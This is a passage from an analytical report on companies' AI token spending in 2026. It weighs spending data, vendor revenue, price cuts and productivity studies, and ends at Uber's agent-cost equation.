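| May | $7,449 | – | $611 | $11.38 |
| July | $7,400 | $7,976 | $650 | $11.95 |
| August | $7,205 | $8,568 | $740 | $14.74 |
| September | $9,568 | About $9,400 | $813 | $15.70 |
| October | $10,200 | – | $801 | $16.32 |

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending by the top 1 percent fell 9.7 percent in August. Roytburg (2026) cited the fall in Fortune as a sign of weakening demand, in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Ramp had warned that the group was small, that late payments could change the result, and that many engineers take holidays in August. Later payments raised the August figure by 19 percent, to well above July's, so spending probably did not fall.

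Between May and October, spending per employee rose by 37 percent in the top group and by 43 percent at the median firm, where the increase was only $5. At $10,200 a month per employee, a firm in the top group spends $122,400 a year, about half of the $250,000 that Jensen Huang wanted an engineer earning $500,000 to use. The percentage increases are approximate because the firms in each group change from month to month and Ramp's sample grew during the period.

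Growth has slowed, though it's hard to say by how much. The average firm's monthly token spending rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24 percent a month. Spending per employee in the top group rose 14.1 percent in the month before the June release and 9 percent in October, but total AI spending on Ramp rose only 1.65 percent in October. If 1 percent of firms account for most of the spending, and those firms raised it by 9 percent, the total should have risen more. The firms that spend the most in total are probably different from those that spend the most per employee, since a company with many employees can have a very large bill without spending an unusual amount on each. The firms with the largest bills may have held their spending roughly flat, as one would expect if limits were working at big companies, but Ramp has not published figures that would confirm this.

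### More tokens for the same money

Ramp also collects token counts from businesses that use its software to track their AI bills. In the week ending 23 October, those businesses used 37.1 percent more tokens than in the week ending 25 September and spent 8.9 percent more, so the average price per token fell by 21 percent. These businesses are more technical than Ramp's customers in general. Their use of AI grew quickly even though they are presumably more careful than most, since they bought a product to monitor their token bills.

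Figures for single weeks can mislead, because the same comparison implies that spending on OpenAI's models fell by about 14 percent, while Kharazian reports that it rose by 2.1 percent in October as a whole. But the gap between tokens and spending is too wide to be explained by some noise of this kind, and Kharazian describes the same pattern over a longer period.

Lower list prices explain part of the gap, and a shift to cheaper models explains some of the rest. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September. Kharazian told Fortune that companies were setting defaults that steered employees towards mid-priced models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. None of the other sources links company policies to the spending data as directly. Kharazian's account is based on conversations with an unstated number of businesses, but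 it matches what Microsoft and others told their staff. It also suggests that limits affected which models companies used more than how many tokens they bought. The shift may not have lasted, because frontier models' share of spending rose slightly in October, to 69.5 percent.

Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and their spending was below its summer peak. Most of the known limits applied to engineers, so caps could have contributed to the decline. But Kharazian notes that engineers' usage was still rising, which suggests cheaper tokens were the main reason. Customer-service departments' share of spending rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, possibly because of chatbots that answer customers' questions. Per-employee spending limits would do little to reduce the cost of those chatbots.

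Most token use still seems to begin with an employee at work. If agents ran evenly through the week, Sunday would account for 14.3 percent of tokens. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5 percent share of ordinary card payments. Agents could still be running unattended on weekdays, since the figures record only when tokens were used. But given this pattern, limits on employees probably affect most of the spending outside customer service.

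In August, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* said that businesses were "hitting their limit on AI spend". It based this on low adoption of Claude Fable 5, then the most expensive model on sale, which made up 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending with the company. This may show a limit on what businesses will pay per token, but not on their total spending, which the same release described as still rising. Spending per employee in the top group has since risen by more than a quarter. Ramp's own data support a less alarming view than its headlines, and the company has some interest in making the subject seem urgent because it sells tools for controlling AI costs.

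### Executive surveys

McKinsey's finding that 93 percent of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets is compatible with a median of $16 per employee, because an overrun can be small. A firm that planned to spend $1,000 and spent $1,300 has exceeded its budget, but it has no reason to ration tokens and won't attract press coverage. Overruns were probably common, but few were large.

In a BCG survey published in January 2026, 94 percent of senior executives planned to continue investing in AI even if it did not pay off that year, Transport Topics reported. They answered before agents had used up anyone's annual budget, so the survey does not measure their reaction to the bills. Companies can also keep investing while limiting employees' use. After its overrun, Uber put more money into AI and capped each employee's use.

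By June, Bain had reported from a global survey that most large companies were struggling to justify their growing AI investment with efficiency gains. The Bloomberg story that Transport Topics reprinted gives no sample size or question wording for either survey, and "struggling to justify" could mean anything from undocumented gains to a failed project. An Accenture survey of UK firms, which Bove cites, found that 90 percent had yet to integrate AI successfully into their business. All three firms sell advice on adopting AI, so they stand to benefit from a result in which clients are committed to the technology but can't yet make it work.

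BCG's Matt Kropp told Bloomberg that rising token costs were "a feature, not a bug", but he also said that few companies knew how to budget for AI and that there was "definitely waste happening". None of the survey results include the number of companies that had set a spending cap, and Huang and colleagues' interviews are the closest thing to a count.

### Goldman Sachs's forecast

Articles about AI costs often mix measured spending with predictions, such as Goldman Sachs's forecast in May of a 24-fold rise in token consumption by 2030. The bank's analysts also expected the growth to worsen a chip shortage over the following 12 to 18 months, according to the Financial Times. A 24-fold rise over about four and a half years means consumption roughly doubles each year. The businesses in Ramp's token sample would reach a 24-fold rise in ten months at their growth rate from late September to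 late October, but that rate is unlikely to last.

Goldman's forecast is for tokens, not spending. Because prices are falling, even a correct forecast would be a poor guide to what companies will pay. Goldman also made the forecast before most of the limits became public, so it can't be used as evidence of their effect.

### The $500 million month

The best-known figure is the $500 million that one client spent on Claude in a month, according to an unnamed consultant who spoke to Axios. In May, Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $47 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That is $3.9 billion a month, of which this client's spending would have been 13 percent. Anthropic's reported growth implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion, or $1.6 billion a month, and the same spending would have been nearly a third of that.

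Anthropic has since filed for a stock-market listing, and its prospectus allows a closer check. The five largest customers accounted for about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Total revenue was about $33 billion, so those five paid an average of around $185 million a month each. The consultant's client would have spent nearly three times that average in its bad month.

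The story is still possible. According to the prospectus, no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue, or roughly $3.3 billion, over the nine months, and a single month of $500 million would be below that limit. SemiAnalysis's estimate for Meta comes to about $350 million a month at list prices, so a few of the world's largest AI users might reach $500 million.

A $500 million bill is much harder to reach through employees' licences at an ordinary company. Anthropic says Claude Code costs an average of up to $250 per developer per month, and at that rate the bill would require two million developers. Business users who do not write code average less than $75 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Even if every employee spent $28,000, the highest entry in Microsoft's spreadsheet, the company would need almost 18,000 employees. Runaway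 software might explain such a bill better than careless staff, but the consultant did not mention any.

Anthropic could have refunded part of the bill, so that its revenue would not include the full amount. Or someone may have confused thousands with millions, since $500,000 would be an ordinary monthly bill for a few hundred engineers who use AI heavily. The comparison with Anthropic's revenue is another reason to leave the story out of any estimate of overspending.

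### Anthropic's slower third quarter

If corporate limits had seriously reduced demand, the effect should have appeared early in Anthropic's revenue, because so many of the limits concerned Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts its annualised revenue at $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026. Anthropic told investors that it would pass $50 billion by the end of July.

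Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, or $68 billion at an annual rate, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose as limits on employees' AI use spread from Uber and Walmart to Microsoft, Citi and Tesla. But growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and the amount of revenue added fell from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

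Limits on employees can explain only a small part of the slowdown. If revenue had grown by another 144 percent, it would have reached about $28 billion in the third quarter, so limits would have had to remove $11 billion of demand to explain the whole shortfall. If limits reduced customers' spending by a tenth, growth without them would have been 63 percent, still far below the earlier rate. A company that more than doubles its revenue in three months can rarely do so again, even if its customers don't limit use.

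Other causes are easier to document. Anthropic reported that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue growth would have been about 52 percent. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have created the pressure to lower prices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, blames a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals'. He says users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter.

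Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement of its rules could slow its growth. Customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms had generated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

The prospectus also contains a figure that fits poorly with a general cutback. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent. This measure normally compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, counting those who left as paying nothing, so the group was paying about nine times as much. Some of those customers could still have cut their spending sharply. Most of the rise may also have come before the limits, since the measure covers a full year.

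The Financial Times wrote in June that efforts to curb costs "could weigh on" the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI. That was a reasonable prediction, and the revenue figures don't rule out a modest effect, but no source measures one.

### OpenAI's $50 billion plateau

OpenAI's revenue looks more like a plateau. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, published by Fortune in early December, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI described itself as "rapidly growing". The $50 billion figure does not seem directly comparable with the $70 billion that circulated in September. Axios reported in October that the higher number included an adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

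The two months of flat revenue came after the main wave of limits, but the timing is weak evidence that the limits caused them. OpenAI's total includes revenue from millions of people who pay for ChatGPT themselves, and employers' policies don't affect those subscriptions. Its business sales were still growing fast well after Uber and Walmart set their caps. Roytburg reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said revenue from businesses rose 32 percent between June and July, although much of that increase seems to have come from winning customers from rivals.

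OpenAI's price cuts are a more likely cause of any recent weakness in its revenue from businesses. In Ramp's token sample, the average price that businesses paid for OpenAI's models fell by 42 percent in the four weeks to 23 October, while the same businesses used about 27 percent more of its tokens. When prices fall like this, a vendor's revenue can stay flat or fall even as its customers use its products more.

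### Google's token counts and Chinese models on OpenRouter

Google's total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month dates from 19 May, too early to reflect the limits. It had grown sevenfold in a year, or about 18 percent a month. When Sundar Pichai announced the total, he said Google had heard that many companies were "already blowing through their annual token budgets, and it's only May". This remark from a seller suggests that overruns extended beyond the companies in the news, though he may also have been glad to advertise the demand.

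Since the start of 2026, Chinese models have overtaken US models in tokens used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many vendors' models through one account. This may be a sign that customers were looking for savings, since Chinese models have lower prices, which the Financial Times attributes to cheaper energy and more efficient models. The corporate limits became public after this lead began, so they can't have started it.

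OpenRouter is also a poor guide to what large US companies buy. Its users have made an effort to compare models, and a company with a contract for Claude or ChatGPT doesn't need it. Only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp used OpenRouter or similar services in August. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese vendor, accounted for 0.2 percent of tokens in October. Token counts also exaggerate the shift in spending, because cheap tokens bring in little revenue. When US companies economised, they mostly seem to have moved to cheaper American models.

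### How vendors responded on price

In June, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called cost a "huge issue" for customers. Landymore reported the same month that OpenAI was considering lowering its prices because it expected a price war with Anthropic.

Over the following months, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80 percent, which Friar said made it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic made its own cuts in August. In October it launched Haiku 5.5 at 90 percent below its earlier price to match Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 had reduced customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5. Its list price is only 20 percent lower, so the new model presumably also needs fewer tokens.

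Customers' complaints and competition between vendors would both produce cuts like these, and they are hard to separate because buyers with strict budgets also compare prices. Kharazian put more weight on competition. Anthropic charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI for most of the year, which suggested that its customers would pay extra for Claude, but he thought this advantage was "wearing down" as OpenAI gained share on price. SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, could add to the pressure. The share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3 percent.

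Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that she would love "to get us away from token-counting" and to charge businesses only for completed work. Under metered billing, customers also pay when an agent opens the same file twice or makes a failed attempt. If OpenAI charged for finished tasks, it would bear those costs itself and would have to agree with each customer on what counts as finished.

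## Studies of what the spending produced

Most of the people who argued loudest in 2026 about whether AI spending pays had a commercial interest in the answer. Jensen Huang of Nvidia justified the large token budgets he proposed in March by saying that engineers "could be amplified 10 times", according to Fortune (2026). He compared an engineer who did without tokens to a chip designer who insisted on paper and pencil instead of design software (The Decoder, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"*). His figure of $250,000 in tokens for an engineer paid $500,000 came from what he called a thought experiment, not a measurement. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which depends on companies buying tokens, had just reached $62.3 billion, 75 percent more than a year earlier.

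Matt Kropp of BCG gave a more modest reason for accepting large bills. His phrase "a feature, not a bug" meant that companies were right to push employees towards AI and that rising token costs came with it. Transport Topics reported that restricting the tools just as people learned to use them "could be counterproductive". Kropp's division, BCG X, makes its money by helping clients implement AI.

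Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, took the opposite side on CNBC on 1 July. He said American businesses were privately "livid" because they were "paying for tokens that create no value" and giving away their intellectual property. Quartz (2026) reported that he blamed per-token pricing. Karp was there to discuss a product that Palantir had launched with Huang's company, Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data*. The Star-Telegram pointed out that Palantir's own platform runs on models from the companies he was criticising. Palantir gains if customers decide that the value lies in the software around a model. Karp's evidence was what customers had told him in private, which nobody else can check.

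### The gain needed to break even

Suppose an employee costs $25,000 a month, including benefits and overhead, and produces work worth the same amount. If the employer also pays *A* dollars a month for AI, the value of that work has to rise by at least a fraction *A*/25,000 to cover the AI spending.

| AI spending per month | Where the figure comes from | Gain needed | Equivalent in a 40-hour week |
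|---|---|---|---|
| $167 | $2,000 a year | 0.7% | 16 minutes |
| $1,500 | Uber's cap for one tool | 6% | 2.4 hours |
| $7,500 | Ramp's top 1 percent of firms | 30% | 12 hours |
| $12,500 | Huang's ratio | 50% | 20 hours |

The first row is the most relevant to ordinary large companies. SemiAnalysis found that many technology-minded companies in the Fortune 500 spend well under $2,000 a year per employee, and a gain of 0.7 percent is too small for most employers to detect. At Huang's ratio, the employee would have to produce 50 percent more to cover the cost. That is far less than the tenfold amplification he predicted, so if he were roughly right about the benefit, the price would hardly matter.

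A percentage saved on one task is a smaller percentage of the whole working week. Transport Topics reported that McKinsey's staff save 30 percent of the time they used to spend gathering and analysing data. If that work took up a fifth of the week, they save 6 percent of the week. That is just enough to pay for $1,500 of AI, and only if they use the spare hours for work worth their pay.

The sum also leaves out colleagues' time. An employee who costs $25,000 a month costs about $150 an hour. If the extra output takes other people *h* hours a month to review, the gain needed becomes

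(*A* + 150*h*)/25,000

Ten hours of review cost as much as $1,500 of tokens, so adding them to that spending doubles the required gain from 6 to 12 percent. At a company that spends $167 per employee on AI, those ten hours would cost nine times as much as the AI. Token limits reduce this cost only if they also reduce the amount of work that needs checking.

The result depends on the assumption that the employee's work is worth what it costs. If an engineer's work brings in $50,000 a month, a gain of only 3 percent covers $1,500.

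### Code volume and value

Few employers can put a dollar value on an engineer's monthly output, so researchers count lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests instead. All of these can rise without customers getting anything more. An AI model may write twenty lines where ten would do, and a developer can split one change into three. Pull request counts also include those that fix faults in earlier ones or add features nobody uses. "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI," Vincent Gusdorf of the credit-rating agency Moody's told the Associated Press.

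DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, also attributes tokenmaxxing to the difficulty of measuring value, saying the industry "falls back on the easiest thing to count". Andrew Macdonald faced the same problem as an executive at Uber, where he could not connect AI use to useful features. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, expected people to laugh at the practice within a year. The studies below differ mainly in which stage of software development they measure, from writing code to delivering it to customers.

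### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single employer. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company set no limit on tokens. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers were mostly at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

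Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company met its target in the tenth month, but little changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept rising with further use.

Some of that doubling would have happened anyway, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's pull requests by 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave estimates of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with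 use, because they treat much of the steep rise in early 2026 as a general trend rather than an effect of AI.

He and colleagues also looked for signs that developers were gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pull requests would have shrunk it. Features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which rules out a sudden collapse in quality. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, since teams often keep slow or confusing code for years.

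Code reviewers' average workload doubled, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, as automated reviewers took over more of the work. AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to get from a first human review to approval, even after adjusting for their size.

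Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. The AI cost of each pull request therefore went from roughly $1.60 to $19. The extra spending works out to about $45 per additional pull request.

That is still small compared with an engineer's pay: someone who costs $25,000 a month would have to produce only 3.4 percent more to cover the $856. If the tools increased pull requests by 14 percent, the lowest estimate, they would pay for themselves as long as the extra pull requests were worth at least a quarter as much as ordinary ones. If they also added ten hours of review a month, the extra pull requests would have to be worth two thirds as much. If the increase was 46 percent, a fifth would be enough even with the added review. The company therefore probably got its money back, but conditions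 there were unusually favourable because it was keen on AI and had many new projects. In code begun before 2022, the measured gain was only 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software development further towards its release to customers. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of which AI tools they used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

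The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

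A company could truthfully report from these results that its code output had risen by 1,630 percent, its commits by 180 percent or its releases by 30 percent. The number of releases is the closest of these measures to something a customer might notice, but it may understate the gain because a release can contain more improvements than it used to.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking numbers by weak links. Code has to pass through review, testing and decisions about what to ship, and people still do much of that work. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For a single stage in which code *X* and human effort *H* carry equal weight, and both start at 1, that elasticity gives an output of

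*Y* = (0.5*X*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. Once code is plentiful, an hour of a reviewer's time is therefore worth more than another batch of tokens. This calculation uses invented equal weights and is simpler than the paper's multi-stage model, but both show the same pattern.

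They also found that new applications had increased since the middle of 2025 on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, with little change on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen on any of the four sites, and a growing share had almost no users. The applications may have been poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data cannot show which.

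These results don't apply directly to Uber or Walmart. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and a retailer can benefit from a better stock system that never appears in an app store. As a rough guide, though, releases rose 30 percent when pull requests rose 150 percent, or a fifth as much. If that ratio held at the company He and colleagues studied, its 46 percent gain would shrink to about 9 percent. That would easily cover the cost of the tokens, and would roughly break even once ten hours of review were included.

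### METR's slowdown and the attempt to repeat it

Sceptics often cite a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to do some of their tasks with AI and others without it. The tasks took about 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers had expected AI to save them time.

Random assignment makes this study stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. But its participants were experts working on code they already knew well, and they used tools from early 2025, before the agents that led to the high bills of 2026. He et al. also found weak results in older code, which fits the same pattern.

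METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. In its February update, METR (2026) called the resulting data an unreliable signal and said the refusals had probably made the benefit look too small. It thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but described its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

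*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis by a blogger, found an average speedup of 6 percent. The speedup was 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. Taken at face value, the 6 percent average would just about pay for $1,500 a month. The true figure is probably higher, for the reason METR gave. The second experiment therefore does not support the idea that AI still slows programmers down, but it is not much help in setting a budget.

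### Tokens and output among heavy users

Spending caps mainly affect heavy users, and most of the evidence about these users comes from companies that sell measurement software. The largest sample is in Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026), which covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. Jellyfish could match token use to pull requests for about 7,500 of those developers.

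Developers in the bottom fifth by spending used about $3 of tokens in the quarter and merged an average of 11 pull requests, while those in the top fifth used $1,822 and merged 23. Jellyfish puts the AI cost of a pull request at $0.28 in the bottom fifth and $89.32 in the top fifth, and concludes that extreme use is not cost-effective.

That conclusion ignores salaries. If a developer costs $25,000 a month, or $75,000 a quarter, then a pull request cost about $6,800 from the light users and $3,300 from the heavy users, including pay. The heavy users' pull requests cost less by this measure, even though each additional one was associated with about $150 of tokens. But Jellyfish compared different people. Its heaviest users may have been more productive before they used AI, or may have had jobs that involve many small changes. He and colleagues found that early adopters at their company had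 already been far ahead of their coworkers, so the first explanation is a real possibility.

Jellyfish found that developers in the top tenth used about 69 million tokens per pull request, while the median developer used 7 million. The company summarises this as ten times the tokens for twice the output. But the tenfold gap is per pull request, so a developer who produced twice as many pull requests at that rate would use twenty times the tokens in total.

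A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), cited by He et al., compared the same engineers in different weeks. It found about 40 percent more pull requests in an engineer's heaviest weeks of AI use. Stable differences in talent cannot explain this increase, but workload can, since an engineer with a deadline will both write more code and use AI more often.

Larridin, which tracks companies' AI spending, found bigger differences in much smaller groups. The median engineer in its data used $213 of AI a week, or about $920 a month, and the 90th percentile was $911 a week. In one group that relied heavily on AI, output reached 6.2 times that of the group's lightest spenders, compared with 1.9 times in a group that used little AI. Each group had 27 to 46 engineers, so there were only a handful in each spending band, and Larridin could see only part of the code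 at the company where engineers used little AI.

None of these studies assigned budgets at random, so they cannot show what would happen if a heavy user's allowance were halved. Bai and colleagues came closer by comparing attempts at the same task, and found that more expensive attempts were hardly more successful. However, their agents worked without a person who could interrupt them, and engineers who spend a lot may be working on harder problems.

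### The claim that 18 percent of spending reaches products

Coverage of The Wall Street Journal's report on AI rationing spread the claim that only about 18 percent of what companies spend on AI coding reaches finished products. The figure comes from Entelligence's *Token Maxxing Is Making Engineering Teams Slower* (2026), published in May. Entelligence sells software that reviews code and tracks faults. It examined more than a million pull requests from 2,444 organisations and divided each dollar of AI spending into four parts:

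- 44 cents for bug fixes and maintenance
- 27 cents for code that developers rewrote or deleted within a week
- 11 cents for review that caught nothing
- 18 cents for new features that reached users

Entelligence does not appear to have tracked actual spending to reach this result. The 44 cents is the share of pull requests at the median organisation that fixed bugs or maintained existing systems. The 27 cents matches the industry benchmark that Entelligence quotes for the share of lines of code that are rewritten, but its own median is 25 percent. It does not explain how it arrived at the 11 cents. The 18 cents is what remains of the dollar after subtracting the other three amounts.

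These shares measure different things, so they can't be subtracted from one another in this way. A line rewritten as part of a bug fix, for example, is subtracted from the total twice. When Entelligence sorted the work directly, it classed 24.7 percent as features and innovation and could not classify another 31.4 percent. By the company's own definitions, the share of new work could be between about 25 and 56 percent.

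The definitions are also strict. They assign no value to repairing a shop's broken payment page or to a security update. Software teams spent much of their time on maintenance long before they had AI, and Entelligence acknowledges that it has no data from before these organisations adopted it. It is also a mistake to convert 18 percent of spending into "$18,000 of shipped product value" per $100,000, because a feature can be worth far more or less than the tokens used to produce it cost.

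Entelligence's other main finding was that weekly reversed pull requests grew 3.7-fold, from 10 to a peak of 37, while all pull requests grew 2.6-fold over twelve weeks. Reversals rose from 0.4 percent of pull requests to roughly 0.6 percent. With only ten reversals at the start, chance could have affected the increase, and He and colleagues found no such rise over a much longer period. Entelligence also offers its own product as the remedy, promising that "The $0.18 grows." An employer cannot reliably judge its return on AI from the 18 percent figure.

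### $2,400 a day at OpenAI

While other companies were setting caps, OpenAI's researchers were using more AI every month. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, OpenAI reported on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), up from a little over $600 in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). That fourfold rise in about two months is consistent with the growth rate in Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

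At $2,400 a day, the median researcher would exhaust Uber's monthly allowance for one tool before the end of the first day. Over 21 working days, the spending would come to $50,400. To justify that expense, an employee who costs $25,000 over the same period would have to produce three times as much. OpenAI's researchers presumably cost much more, and OpenAI does not pay list price for its own models. But the computing is still not free, because when capacity is short, the computers its researchers use could have served paying customers.

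In October the agents finished 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded on 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

These success rates limit how much an employer can spend on each attempt without losing money. A three-hour task costs $450 of an employee's time at $150 an hour. If an agent succeeds 79 percent of the time and a failure saves nothing, the employer can spend up to about $355 per attempt, including the cost of checking the work. At 46 percent the limit is $207, and at 25 percent it is about $112, which 45 minutes of checking would use up. Longer tasks need more supervision. Fortune reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step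 in.

OpenAI has reasons to spend that ordinary companies lack. It is trying to automate AI research, and finding a better training method a month early could be worth more to it than the whole bill. It also benefits commercially when heavy use looks normal. The report does not establish that the spending paid off, because the outputs it tracks include lines of code changed and experiments run, which measure activity, much like the counts Uber's managers complained about. It does show that OpenAI, a well-informed buyer, considers spending far above Huang's ratio worth trying.

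### The last thousand dollars

AI spending can pay for itself overall even when part of it loses money. Suppose an engineer's first $1,000 of tokens in a month adds $4,000 of value, and the second $1,000 adds $400. The average return is $2.20 per dollar, but the marginal return on the second $1,000 is only 40 cents per dollar. A cap at $1,000 would raise the employer's net gain from $2,400 to $3,000. An executive who cites the average return and a finance director who wants a cap can therefore both be right.

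The break-even calculation tests only the average, and the evidence on the average goes against Karp. Gains of 14 to 46 percent in pull requests, or 30 percent in releases, are hard to reconcile with the claim that tokens create no value, even after a large discount for review and unwanted software. The gains also give little support to Huang, because the clearest ones came at a company that spent $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, about a fifteenth of what his ratio implies for an engineer who costs $25,000 a month.

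Most of the evidence suggests that marginal returns fall as use grows. In the study by He and colleagues, the cost of a pull request rose as the company's use grew, and in Jellyfish's data it was higher among heavier users. If review is the bottleneck, as Demirer and colleagues argue, returns should fall steeply unless the employer also adds reviewers or finds a safe way to do without them.

Kropp's argument is the best reason to hesitate before cutting AI spending. Using their less conservative method, He and colleagues found that the gain from adopting AI grew from about 50 percent after three months to 99 percent after nine. Some of the spending that looks wasteful in the first months may therefore be the cost of learning. But better models were released over the same period, and the researchers could not separate their effect from that of learning.

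An employer could measure the marginal return directly by giving randomly chosen engineers a higher allowance for six months, then comparing what they delivered to customers, and how much review it took, with other engineers' results. Uber's existing spending tiers would make such a trial fairly simple. No company with a cap seems to have published such a trial.

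## Cost measurements before and after the changes

Uber has published the most detailed record of how a company's AI costs changed after it tried to reduce them. Uday Kiran Medisetty's engineering post of 27 August breaks the bill into parts and describes what Uber did about each. AT&T, Coinbase and Databricks have reported savings of a similar size in less detail.

### Uber's cost equation

Medisetty divides spending on agents into six terms:

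total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A session is one continuous piece of work with an agent. A turn is one instruction and everything the agent does in response to it. A request is a single call to the model, and one turn can contain dozens. Uber wants the number of users and sessions to grow. Vendors set the price of each model's tokens, though Uber can choose the model. Most of Uber's engineering work therefore goes into the three terms in the middle.

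Because the terms multiply, modest reductions in several of them can greatly reduce the total cost. Suppose Uber made 10 percent fewer requests per turn, sent 20 percent fewer tokens per request and paid 30 percent less per token. A session would then cost 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 times as much as before, or about half. But reducing one term can raise another. A weaker model may need more turns to finish a task, and an agent with a shorter context may have to open the same file again.

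Uber also uses the equation to explain monthly changes in its bill. It attributes part of each change to the number of users, then part to requests per user, and the rest to tokens per request. The parts add up to the whole change, but their sizes depend on the order in which they are calculated. Suppose a company goes from 100 users costing $10 each to 200 users costing $5 each, so its bill stays at $1,000. If it counts the new users first, they added $1,000 and the lower cost per user saved $1,000. If it counts the lower cost first, each of those amounts is $500. Both calculations are correct, so any claim about how much efficiency saved should include the method used.

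### Results from February to August

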